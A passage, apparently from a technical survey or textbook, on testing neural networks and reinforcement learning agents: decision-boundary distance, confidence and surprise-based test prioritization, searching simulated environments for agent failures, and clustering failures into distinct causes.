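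distance = |g(x)| / ‖w‖

The weights are the gradient of the score difference g, so they describe how fast g changes with each input value. The distance to the boundary is g divided by the length of this gradient.

In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input. Close to x, the lead is approximately g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ, which gives the first-order estimate

distance ≈ |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖

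The estimate gets worse farther from the boundary. Suppose the lead is x² − 0.25, so the boundary is at 0.5. At 0.6, the lead is 0.11 and the gradient is 1.2, so the estimated distance is 0.092, while the true distance is 0.1. At 1, the estimate is 0.375, while the true distance is 0.5.

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. For example, if the top class leads the second class by 1 and the gradient of that lead has length 0.5, the boundary between them is about 2 away. If the top class leads the third class by 2 and the gradient of that lead has length 4, the boundary with the third class is only about 0.5 away.

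### Why confidence is not a distance

Most classifiers turn raw scores into confidences with the softmax function, p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ exp(f_j). With two classes, the confidence in the leading class is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g is its score minus the other class's score.

Suppose that in the one-number network, the score for "high" leads the score for "low" by 10 × (x − 0.53). At x = 0.60, the lead is 0.7 and the confidence is 67%. Doubling both scores raises the lead to 1.4 and the confidence to 80%, and multiplying the original scores by ten raises the confidence to 99.9%. The input is still 0.07 from the boundary at 0.53, because the gradient grows by the same factor as the lead.

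Testers mostly need to know the order of inputs by distance from the boundary, not the distances themselves, and that order is preserved in this example. *RiskBlend* (2026) claims that with two classes, DeepGini, a common uncertainty score, is equivalent to a monotonic transformation of the distance from the boundary, so it would put inputs in the same order. This is true of a linear classifier, where the gradient has the same length for every input. It can fail in a neural network, where that length can vary. An input with a lead of 2 and a gradient of length 10 is about 0.2 from the boundary, while one with a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 1 is about 1 away. The network is more confident about the first input even though it is nearer the boundary.

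With three or more classes, doubling the scores can even change which of two images gets the higher confidence. Suppose image A's top class scores 1 above one rival, image B's top class scores 1.5 above each of two rivals, and all other classes score far lower. The network's confidence is 73% for A and 69% for B. After doubling, it is 88% for A and 91% for B.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls a network margin-consistent if ordering inputs by the lead of the top raw score over the second-highest gives the same order as their distance from the boundary. The paper measures how well the two orders match with Kendall's rank correlation, which a tester can compute on a sample of images. It is the share of image pairs that both orders rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A value of 1 means that the lead ranks the images exactly as distance does.

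### Scores based on uncertainty

Three common scores use only the confidences. The simplest is 1 minus the highest confidence. The top-two margin is the gap between the two highest confidences, and testers subtract it from 1 so that a high value means high uncertainty. DeepGini is

DeepGini(x) = 1 − Σ p_c²

where the sum runs over all classes c. For confidences of 0.5 and 0.5, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. For 0.9 and 0.1, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18.

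| Confidences | 1 − highest | 1 − top-two margin | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The second input is exactly on a decision boundary, but only the top-two margin ranks it first. The other two scores rank the third input first because they are highest where all classes tie.

Other scores measure how much several predictions for the same input disagree. An ensemble gets these predictions from a group of separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from one network by running it many times with random neurons switched off. If 150 of 200 runs output "5", the disagreement is 1 − 150/200, or 0.25.

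### Scores based on surprise

Surprise adequacy compares the activations an input produces with those the training data produced. Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* and gave two ways to compute it.

Likelihood-based surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the estimated density of training activations around those of the new input. A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2. For classifiers, the estimate uses only training inputs that the network puts in the same class as the new one.

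Distance-based surprise is a ratio:

DSA(x) = (distance from x to a) / (distance from a to b)

Here a is the training input nearest to x that the network puts in the same class as x, and b is the training input nearest to a that it puts in a different class. Distances are measured between activations, not pixels, and the second distance is measured from a, not x.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so every image is a point in a plane. One training image of a 5 is at (0, 0), one of a 6 is at (4, 0), and the boundary runs halfway between them. The network classifies all four images in the table as 5.

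| Position | Distance to boundary | Distance to the training 5 | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| (1.9, 0) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 / 4 = 0.475 |
| (−3, 0) | 5 | 3 | 3 / 4 = 0.75 |

Kim, Feldt and Yoo suggest that inputs closer to a class boundary are more surprising. The first three images fit this, but the last is the most surprising and also the farthest from the boundary. The 2019 survey *Machine Learning Testing* left open whether surprise can approximate a model's behaviour boundaries. The example suggests that surprise can't do so alone, because it can be high either when an input is close to another class or when it is far from anything familiar.

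Surprise coverage applies the measure to a whole test set. The tester divides the range from 0 to an upper limit into equal intervals and calculates the share that contain at least one test. With a limit of 1 and four intervals, the four images above fall into three of the intervals, so coverage is 75%. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising without being relevant, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

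In the original experiments, the network was less accurate on the more surprising test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the results depended heavily on which layer was used to measure surprise. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also used surprise to tell ordinary images from ones altered by an attack, and measured success by the chance that an altered image scores higher than an ordinary one. For one attack on digits, this chance was 99.6% with likelihood-based surprise in one layer and 38% in another, below the 50% expected from guessing.

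Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, repeated this kind of test on 100 networks of the same design, each trained separately on MNIST. On the same measure, distance-based surprise averaged 97% for attacked images and 84% for realistically corrupted ones. Likelihood-based surprise averaged 92% and 78%, and its result for attacked images ranged from 88% to 96% across training runs. They also made the calculation much faster. Using a third of the training data lowered distance-based surprise's detection of attacked images by less than 1%.

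In these experiments, detecting an altered image counts as a success even if the network classifies the image correctly. The results therefore show that surprise detects unfamiliar inputs, but not that it detects failures.

### Which scores put failures first

Researchers usually judge a ranking by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD):

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + … + TF_M) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N)

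N is the number of inputs, M is the number of failures, and TF₁ to TF_M are the failures' positions in the ranking. If two of ten inputs fail and the ranking puts them first and third, APFD is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20, or 85%. A random order gives about 50%. The best possible value is 1 − M / (2N), so if the network gets 30% of the inputs wrong, no ranking can exceed 85%.

The most careful comparison is *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022). They trained 100 networks for each of four tasks and compared 39 ways of ranking the test inputs. In the table, the first figure is the average APFD on ordinary test inputs, and the second is the average on a set that also contains corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or misspelt reviews.

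| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2%, 87.8% | 86.4%, 72.4% | 70.9%, 68.9% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| 1 − highest confidence | 98.2%, 88.1% | 86.4%, 72.3% | 70.8%, 68.8% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| Top-two margin | 98.2%, 88.6% | 86.3%, 71.8% | 70.6%, 68.5% | 73.5%, 68.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 97.4%, 90.6% | 83.7%, 73.1% | – | 60.4%, 56.6% |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5%, 69.7% | 76.7%, 71.5% | 61.2%, 57.9% | 66.2%, 65.2% |
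| Likelihood-based surprise | 87.5%, 65.1% | 61.0%, 64.3% | 49.8%, 47.3% | 55.8%, 56.1% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 54.0%, 44.5% | 38.7%, 45.5% | 49.2%, 50.8% | 60.1%, 54.0% |

The three scores based on confidences are practically tied. On film reviews they tie exactly, because they always produce the same ranking when there are only two classes. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and taking the highest confidence, although researchers had proposed DeepGini as a new method. Both forms of surprise did worse on every task and took much longer. Distance-based surprise took about 18 minutes to rank the digits, compared with a second or two for DeepGini.

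The values for CIFAR-10 are lower partly because those networks were only about 69% accurate, so no ranking could score above roughly 85%. This limit explains less of the result for film reviews, where the networks were about 84% accurate and the highest possible score was about 92%. The average misclassified review was 26% of the way down the list, although a perfect ranking would have put all the misclassified reviews in the first 16%. The networks must have been fairly confident about many of their wrong answers.

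The same study tested whether these scores help choose inputs for retraining. The gains over choosing at random were small, at most 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and about 1.5 on corrupted ones. Distance-based surprise did about as well as the uncertainty scores in this test. Kim, Feldt and Yoo had reported an improvement of up to 77.5% from retraining on inputs with a wider range of surprise scores, but that is a relative increase for one attack, from 15.6% accuracy to roughly 28%.

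In a newer comparison, *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) got mostly similar results for the simple scores. They tested 22 existing methods on six image and text datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an attacked version. The plain confidence scores had better average ranks than nearly all the methods designed more recently for prioritization. Surprise did poorly, with most results close to 50%, but Li and colleagues ranked inputs by surprise coverage, which Weiss and Tonella had found gives worse rankings than using the surprise values directly.

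Distance-based surprise finds more errors than DeepGini in some settings. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) counts the misclassified digits each method selected in three MNIST settings. DeepGini averaged 69, 62 and 51, and distance-based surprise averaged 45, 79 and 60. Random selection found 7 or fewer, so both scores are clearly useful on digits.

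### How attacks change the result

DeepGini's original evaluation reported an APFD above 98% on digits altered by adversarial attacks. Weiss and Tonella consider this test unfair because DeepGini easily finds the images that many attacks produce. These attacks make the smallest change that causes a wrong answer, so the image ends up just past the boundary, where the network spreads its confidence over several classes.

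Li and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. On their attacked versions of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, DeepGini scored between 49.6% and 51.6%, no better than a random order. They mixed five attacks, including DeepFool, which stops as soon as the class changes. Others, such as BIM and PGD, can keep pushing an image farther into the wrong class, and the network is then as confident about many of its errors as about its correct answers. This confidence probably explains the difference, so results on attacked images depend partly on where the attack stops.

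### Whether errors lie near the boundary

There is some evidence that errors on ordinary images lie near the learned boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that misclassified images tend to be significantly closer to it than correctly classified ones. The paper attributes this to training, which penalizes wrong answers and so moves the boundary towards the images that the network gets wrong. Many of these images end up on the correct side, and the rest end up close to the boundary. This explanation works best for training images, since errors on test images do not affect training.

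Nearly every image is very close to some boundary in pixel space, so a misclassified image can be closer than average without standing out much.

Measuring the distance to the intended boundary is usually impossible, but *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) does it with artificial drawings of curves. The task is to say whether a curve crosses itself, which has a definite answer, and the paper estimates how far each drawing is from the point where that answer changes. Of the misclassified drawings, 53% were within a small fixed distance of this boundary, compared with 6% of the regular ones.

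Errors were therefore about nine times as common near the intended boundary as among all drawings. If the network were wrong on 2% of all drawings, it would be wrong on about one in six of those near the boundary and about 1% of the others. This supports testing near the boundary as an efficient way to find failures. But 47% of the errors were farther away, even in a task with no ambiguous labels or unfamiliar objects.

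### Confident errors

A confident error can still be close to the boundary. The one-number network's isolated failure region runs from 0.80 to 0.82, so no input in it is more than 0.01 from a boundary. If the lead changed by 1,000 for each unit of input, the lead at 0.81 would be 10 and the network would be 99.995% confident in its wrong answer. Dividing the lead by the gradient would show that 0.81 is near a boundary, but every score based on confidence would rank it near the end of the list.

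Other errors are both confident and far from the boundary. A network trained without any pedestrians in wheelchairs might confidently classify all of them as "no pedestrian". The failure region would then be large, and testing the inputs closest to the boundary first would leave most of that region until last, even if the distances were exact.

The share of errors that confidence misses varies widely between tasks. On ordinary MNIST digits, the average failure in Weiss and Tonella's rankings came less than 2% of the way down the list, so the networks made few confident errors. Confidence misses far more errors in malware classification. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that on one dataset, the 400 samples rated most uncertain contained, on average, no more than a third of a month's errors, whichever confidence score was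 used. Some of the misses could be due to the limit of 400, which might be smaller than the number of errors in a bad month.

Testers can use confidence in the same way to rank programs that language models write, even though these models have no boundary between a few fixed classes. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that 46.0% of the programs CodeLlama wrote for a set of short tasks were correct. Among the tenth with the highest confidence, 65.8% were correct. The incorrect programs in that tenth made up about 6% of all failures, compared with the 10% expected if confidence were unrelated to correctness. In another comparison, none of the programs in CodeLlama's most confident quarter passed.

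Combining uncertainty with unfamiliarity catches some confident errors. Li and colleagues built a tool, DuFP, that looks at which training examples have similar activations to a new input. It computes two scores:

ambiguity = P(strongest rival class) / P(predicted class)

atypicality = 1 / (density of the predicted class's training examples around the input)

DuFP rescales ambiguity and atypicality to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, with default weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It had the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 settings and the second-highest in the other four. On the attacked versions of Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where DeepGini did no better than chance, DuFP's APFD was about 66%. On average, its APFD was 5.9% higher than DeepGini's in relative terms. However, it took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes per dataset, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second. Most of the benefit came from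 ambiguity, which suggests that many failures in these datasets were near a boundary between classes.

DuFP would still miss an image like the one at (0.2, 0) in the plane if it actually showed a 6. The network's activations for that image are almost the same as for a typical 5, so the image is neither ambiguous nor atypical. Every score in this section would rank it near the end, and a tester would probably find it only by labelling some inputs chosen at random.

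## Searching environment settings for failures of reinforcement learning agents

Labelling a random sample is practical when each input is a single image. It takes much longer when the network controls a car or a robot, because the tester has to run the system for a while to see whether it fails.

An agent is a program that chooses one action after another. Its policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks the next action based on what the agent observes. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error so that the agent collects as much reward as possible, such as points for staying upright. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. The environment setting is everything the tester can choose before the episode starts, such as a robot's pose or the shape of a track.

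A test generator for agents searches for settings in which the agent fails. DeepJanus searched over roads in a similar way, although its cars had learned by imitating an autopilot rather than by reinforcement learning. Each test input leads to a whole episode, in which an early mistake can change everything the agent observes later. The outcome is usually easy to judge, because the simulator can detect that a robot has fallen or a car has hit a wall.

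Researchers often describe reinforcement learning tasks as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) presents a tool for testing models that solve such processes.

### The boundary as a level of failure probability

The same setting can lead to success in one episode and failure in the next, because the environment or the policy may involve chance. Each setting x therefore has a failure probability:

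F(x) = P(the agent fails, given that the episode starts from x)

The tester chooses a threshold τ, and the boundary is the set of settings where F(x) = τ. If F rises steadily from 0% to 100% as a bend gets sharper, changing τ from 25% to 50% moves the boundary by a quarter of the range of sharpness, although the agent has not changed.

Testers can only estimate F by running episodes. Suppose an agent's true failure probability in one setting is 30%, and it fails in 3 of 10 episodes. The table shows five invented repeats of this trial with a threshold of 25%.

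| Trial | Failures in 10 episodes | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30% | failing |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | passing |
| 3 | 4 | 40% | failing |
| 4 | 1 | 10% | passing |
| 5 | 3 | 30% | failing |

With ten episodes, there is a 38% chance of seeing two or fewer failures and putting the setting on the wrong side of the boundary. The chance of misplacing it falls to about 16% with 100 episodes and about 2% with 400. Ten episodes give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If three of them fail, the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60%.

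Just one of these errors can make bisection discard the half that contains the boundary. A search that tries many settings will also return false alarms. If the agent's true failure probability is only 15%, a ten-episode trial still puts the setting above the threshold 18% of the time. Rerunning the returned settings with new episodes would remove many of these false alarms.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

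Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tackled agents that fail very rarely. If an agent fails with probability p in a random episode, the chance that n episodes show no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If an agent fails in a random episode with a small probability p, a tester who runs 1/p episodes has about a 37% chance of seeing no failure. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p episodes. In one task, agents had to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing, and the median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would therefore need about 330,000 random episodes to be 95% sure of seeing a fall, whereas training the agent took fewer than 300,000.

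Their solution uses records from training, when earlier versions of the agent failed more often. A second network, the failure predictor, learns from these records to estimate the probability of failure. Its inputs are the setting, how far training had progressed, and how much random exploration the agent was doing at the time. The records leave out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often. The search then works as follows:

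1. Draw a large number of settings at random (1,000 tracks or 10,000 starting poses).
2. Use the predictor to find the one with the highest estimated failure probability.
3. Run the agent in that setting.
4. Repeat with a new random draw until the agent fails.

To explain why this can work, Uesato and colleagues consider a failure probability of the form g(x) × h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of setting x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent version θ. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, its records contain 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor's estimate of h for the final agent may be far off, but this error changes the estimates for all settings by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

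The method breaks down when the final agent fails in different ways from its predecessors. Suppose early versions of a driving agent crash on sharp bends, while the final version handles these but goes too fast after long straights. The predictor would keep choosing sharp bends, and the search could take longer than random testing.

This did not happen in the experiments. In the driving task, the setting was the shape of a track and a failure was any collision with a wall. The table gives medians over five agents per task. "Replay" means returning to the settings where the agent had failed during training.

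| Task | Random testing | Replay | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, episodes until a failure | 1,000 | – | 5 |
| Humanoid, episodes until a failure | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Driving, time | 2.7 hours | – | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid, time | 77 hours | – | 6 minutes |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid. Replay found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle every recorded setting but still fell in others.

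These results measure how soon a search finds one failure, so a predictor that detected only a single weak spot could do equally well. Uesato and colleagues argue that their predictor covers the failures broadly, because it also gave reliable estimates of the overall failure rate through importance sampling. The search looks for the settings with the highest predicted failure probability, so it is more likely to end up deep inside a failure region than at its boundary.

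### Searching with a surrogate model

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, use a similar predictor but change settings step by step instead of picking the best from a random sample. The predictor is a surrogate model, which takes little compute and is used in place of running the agent. Their tool, Indago, runs the agent only in the setting that the search returns.

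The most successful versions start from a setting in which the agent failed during training. The agent may since have learned to park there, but a change such as turning the car to face the other way could make it fail again. Indago uses the predictor's gradient to choose which quantity to change and in which direction. One version uses hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to the best of several altered copies of the current setting. Another uses a genetic algorithm, which also combines parts of different settings.

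The experiment covered a car that parks, a humanoid robot that walks and a car that drives along a track. Each method produced 100 settings per run, and the table gives the number in which the agent failed, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random sample | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
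| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing and report that it found 50% more failures than sampling. The rounded counts in the table are 27 for hill climbing and 19 for sampling, or about 42% more. In the parking task, hill climbing found no more failures than sampling, and replaying the training failures produced 31 failures, more than either version of Indago.

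For the humanoid and driving tasks, whose simulators involve chance, they ran the agent ten times in each setting and counted the setting as failing if the agent failed in more than half of the runs. A track on which the car crashes in four drives out of ten therefore counts as a pass. The estimate is also rough, since a setting with a true failure probability of 40% would count as failing about one time in six.

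The predictors were surprisingly poor. In records set aside for checking, the agent had failed in only about a quarter of the parking and driving settings that the predictor labeled as failures, and in 62% of those for the humanoid. The search still worked because it needs only a rough estimate of which changes make a setting harder.

Predictors have little to learn from if the agent rarely fails in training. Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents in easier environments, which left only 17 usable failures for parking and 13 for driving. They then had the predictor estimate how close the agent came to failing, for example how far the car strayed from the centre of the track. This version of Indago found 3 failures in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving, compared with 1, 1 and 2 for replay. Near misses can therefore make up for some of the missing failures in the predictor's training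 data.

### Whether the failures differ

A search can return many settings that expose the same weakness. To check for this, Biagiola and Tonella grouped similar failing settings into clusters. They separately clustered the agent's trajectories, which record its position over time. They then measured the share of clusters that each method reached and how evenly its failures were spread over them:

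evenness = −Σ η_i × log₂(η_i) / log₂(k)

where η_i is the share of the method's failures in cluster i, and k is the number of clusters. If there are four clusters and a method finds three failures in each, the evenness is 100%. If it finds nine in one cluster and one in each of the others, it still reaches every cluster, but the evenness is only 60%.

In the driving task, the genetic algorithm found 42 failing tracks. The tracks were varied, with an evenness of 98%, but the trajectories had an evenness of only 13%, so the car went wrong in much the same way on most of them. Hill climbing found only 11 failures, with an evenness of 84% for the tracks and 87% for the trajectories. A tester looking for different faults to repair would probably learn more from the hill climbing failures.

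*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on Indago by making variety among the settings a second goal of the search. *DreamTest* (2026) reports that the work on Indago-Nexus, a later version of Indago, compared five kinds of surrogate on the same three tasks and that the best choice depended on the task. *DreamTest* uses a world model, a network that learns how the environment responds to actions, whereas Indago's predictor estimates only the outcome of the episode.

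### The adaptation frontier

The agent does not learn during any of these tests, but in use an agent could continue to learn when its environment changes. *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2022) presents AlphaTest, which searches for the limits of an agent's ability to adapt to such changes. It changes the environment, continues the agent's training there and checks whether the agent adapts.

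The adaptation frontier is the set of pairs of similar environments in which the agent adapts to one but not the other. To measure how similar two environments are, AlphaTest averages the relative differences between their n parameters:

dist(p, q) = (1 / n) × Σ |p_i − q_i| / ((|p_i| + |q_i|) / 2)

Training also involves chance, so AlphaTest repeats it several times and counts the agent as having adapted if more than half of the runs succeed. By default, a run succeeds if the agent's average reward is at most 20% below its original level.

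In a worked example from the paper, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. AlphaTest first makes the cart and pole heavier until the agent cannot adapt, then uses a form of bisection that changes one parameter at a time.

| Step | Cart mass | Pole mass | Training runs that succeed | Adapts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 1.0 | 0.1 | – | yes |
| Much heavier cart and pole | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0 of 3 | no |
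| Cart mass moved halfway back | 5.5 | 4.0 | 1 of 3 | no |
| Pole mass moved halfway back | 5.5 | 2.05 | 2 of 3 | yes |

The last two environments are 0.32 apart, which is below the example's tolerance of 0.5, so they form a frontier pair.

Three runs are weak evidence for such a pair. If the agent's true chance of adapting were 60% in both environments, it would still fail to adapt to the first and adapt to the second in 23% of experiments. More runs would give stronger evidence, but each one is a training session. For this reason, Biagiola and Tonella avoid evolutionary search of the kind DeepJanus uses, even though the original training on their small control tasks took only one to four minutes.

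AlphaTest saves time by assuming that an agent that can't adapt to one environment can't adapt to any that is harder in every parameter, and that an agent that adapts to one environment adapts to all easier ones. These assumptions are plausible for heavier carts but would make AlphaTest miss any isolated failure region. AlphaTest then infers the results for untested combinations from neighbouring ones and reports the share of combinations to which the agent adapts. A second map shows where adapting makes the agent worse in its original environment.

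The frontier depends on the policy, the learning algorithm and the length of training. An agent that fails to adapt in the time allowed might succeed with more training.

### Whether any agent could have succeeded

An agent's failure in a setting is evidence of a weakness only if some agent could have succeeded there. If parked cars block every route to the target space, failing to park is not evidence against the policy. Testing a classifier on an image with no correct answer has the same problem.

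Rules can exclude settings that are obviously impossible. For instance, Indago's parking task never puts a parked car in the target space. But rules cover only the obstacles that someone thought of, so it is safer to have an example of an agent succeeding. Uesato and colleagues took their humanoid's starting poses from recordings of a separately trained agent and left out every recording that ended in a fall, so an agent had stayed upright after each pose at least once.

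After the search, Biagiola and Tonella checked whether the failing settings found by each method were solvable by resuming training in them. The agent learned to succeed in all three tasks, which is good evidence that the settings were solvable, although the extra training could have made the agent worse in other settings. If the agent had kept failing, the settings might have been unsolvable or the training might have been too short. AlphaTest's frontier is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent pushes the cart with a fixed force, and there may be no policy that succeeds when the cart and pole are heavy enough.

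*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that first searches for a reference trace, a sequence of actions that solves the task. When the search reaches an unsafe state, it backs up and tries another action. A boundary state is a state from which one action leads to failure and another lets the episode continue. The tests put the agent in situations near these states to see whether it avoids failure. The boundary states come from the task and the reference search, so the same tests can be used on different agents.

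Another solution is to compare the agent with other agents. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) presents MADRID, which looks for situations in which trained teams make strategic mistakes in simulated eleven-a-side football. It uses MAP-Elites to fill a grid whose axes are the position of the ball and the reference policy. The score is regret, which is how much worse the agent does than a better policy would in the same situation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which also presents MADRID, says that such agents often lack robustness because they overfit to the settings they met in training.

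Regret matters especially when outcomes depend on chance. The table compares three invented settings, using the difference in failure probability as a simple form of regret.

| Setting | Agent fails | Reference agent fails | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| B | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| C | 30% | 2% | 28 points |

A search for the highest failure probability would return A, while a search for the highest regret would return C, where the agent clearly could have done better. With a threshold of 25%, B and C would both count as failing, although the agent does almost as well as the reference in B. Setting A may be impossible, or the agent and the reference may lack the same skill. If they lack the same skill, comparing them hides a real weakness.

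## Counting distinct failures among failing inputs

Papers on test generators usually report how many failing inputs each tool found. Developers also need to know how many different things are wrong with the network. A generator might return a thousand failing images that one repair would fix, or ten that each need a different repair.

### Failing inputs, failure regions, causes and faults

A failure region can contain many failing inputs. The cause is whatever makes the system fail there, such as a lack of night-time photographs in the training data. The fault is the defect that a developer has to repair. In the coolant check, the fault is one wrong operator, which makes a single input fail.

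The one-number network has two failure regions, from 0.50 to 0.53 and from 0.80 to 0.82. A generator that tries every multiple of 0.001 finds about 50 failing inputs in these regions, and one that tries every multiple of 0.0001 finds about 500. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the search, like the sixfold difference between DeepHyperion's feature maps.

Counting faults would avoid this problem, but a network has no faulty lines of code to count. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al.) therefore treats a fault as a distinct cause of wrong predictions. *CAFD* (2026) uses the same definition and calls it "highly misleading" to compare methods by failure rates, because many inputs may fail for the same reason. Under this definition, testers need a rule for deciding when two failures have the same cause. In a keynote on misconceptions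 in deep learning testing, Tonella (2022) asked "What is a unique failure?" and argued that the choice of definitions greatly affects which testing techniques appear effective.

### What could make two failures the same

Suppose a generator finds five failing photographs for a pedestrian classifier.

| Photograph | Seed | Correct answer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Woman crossing at night | A | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
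| 2. Darker copy of photograph 1 | A | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| 3. Man crossing at night | B | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| 4. Wheelchair user by day | C | pedestrian | no pedestrian |
| 5. Statue by day | D | no pedestrian | pedestrian |

There are five failing inputs from four seeds, with three plausible causes (darkness, wheelchairs and statues) and two kinds of wrong answer. A paper could report any of these numbers as the count of failures.

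The simplest rule groups failures by the network's wrong answer. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) defines a fault type as the correct label together with the predicted one, so every 7 that a network classifies as a 1 has the same type. With ten classes, there are at most 90 types. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) counts how many different wrong labels a tool gets from each seed. Both measures are easy to compute, but the first four photographs would all have the same fault type. So would the one-number network's two failure regions, because the network outputs "low" instead of "high" in both.

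Another rule uses the origin of the input. *EMBERS* (2026) presents a tool for testing AI systems that research a question in several stages and write an open-ended answer. It is hard to tell whether two bad answers have the same cause, so the tool treats failures as more likely to be distinct if they come from different seeds or different mutation rules. This is a sensible way to keep a search varied, but an unreliable way to count faults. For example, photographs 1 and 3 have different seeds but probably the same cause.

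Testers can also compare the inputs themselves. Photographs 1 and 2 are close in pixel values, while 1 and 3 may be far apart. On a feature map with brightness as an axis, all three could fall into the same cell. A tester could instead compare which neurons or pixels contributed most to each answer. Zohdinasab compared feature maps with pixel and word highlighting and found that the two gave dissimilar but complementary explanations for the same failing inputs. Grouping failures by one would therefore probably give different groups than grouping by the other.

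Under the rule closest to what developers mean by a fault, two failures are the same if one change repairs both. For example, if adding night-time photographs to the training data fixes the failures on photographs 1, 2 and 3 but not 4, the first three count as the same fault. This requires a training run for every suspected fault, so researchers mostly use the rule to check groups they have already formed with less computation.

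For agents, a failure also includes everything that happens during the episode. *DreamTest* counts failures in two ways, with the same limit on simulator runs. One count leaves out exact replays of known failures, and the other is the number of distinct ways the agent failed.

### Grouping failures by density

The usual procedure for grouping failing images has four steps:

1. Extract features. A network trained on a large collection of photographs, such as VGG-16, turns each failing image into a list of several hundred numbers that describe its shapes, colours and textures.
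2. Reduce the dimensions. A method such as UMAP gives each image a much shorter list of numbers while keeping similar images close together.
3. Cluster by density. An algorithm looks for crowded areas and treats each as a cluster. It labels isolated images as noise.
4. Inspect. A person looks at a few images from each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common.

DBSCAN, a common choice for the third step, takes a distance, ε, and a number, MinPts. An image with at least MinPts neighbours within ε is a core point. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, along with all their neighbours.

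Suppose the second step has reduced ten failing images to one number each: 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 5.0, 5.3, 5.6 and 9.0. The table shows the result for different values of ε when MinPts is 2.

| ε | Clusters | Images in each cluster | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | – | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3, 3 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 6, 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The same ten failures form between zero and three clusters, depending on ε and MinPts. There are two clusters at an ε of 0.25 and two at 0.7, but they contain different images. At an ε of 0.35 there are three clusters, and raising MinPts to 3 removes them all because no image has three neighbours within that distance.

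Researchers usually choose the settings with a score such as the silhouette index, which is high when images are close to their own cluster and far from the others. HDBSCAN, a newer algorithm, keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of ε instead of using a single value. Both methods favour well-separated clusters, but such a cluster can contain failures with different causes, and failures with the same cause can be split across clusters.

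### Geometric diversity and fault estimates

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used this procedure to test whether varied test sets reveal more faults. They measured variety by geometric diversity:

G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

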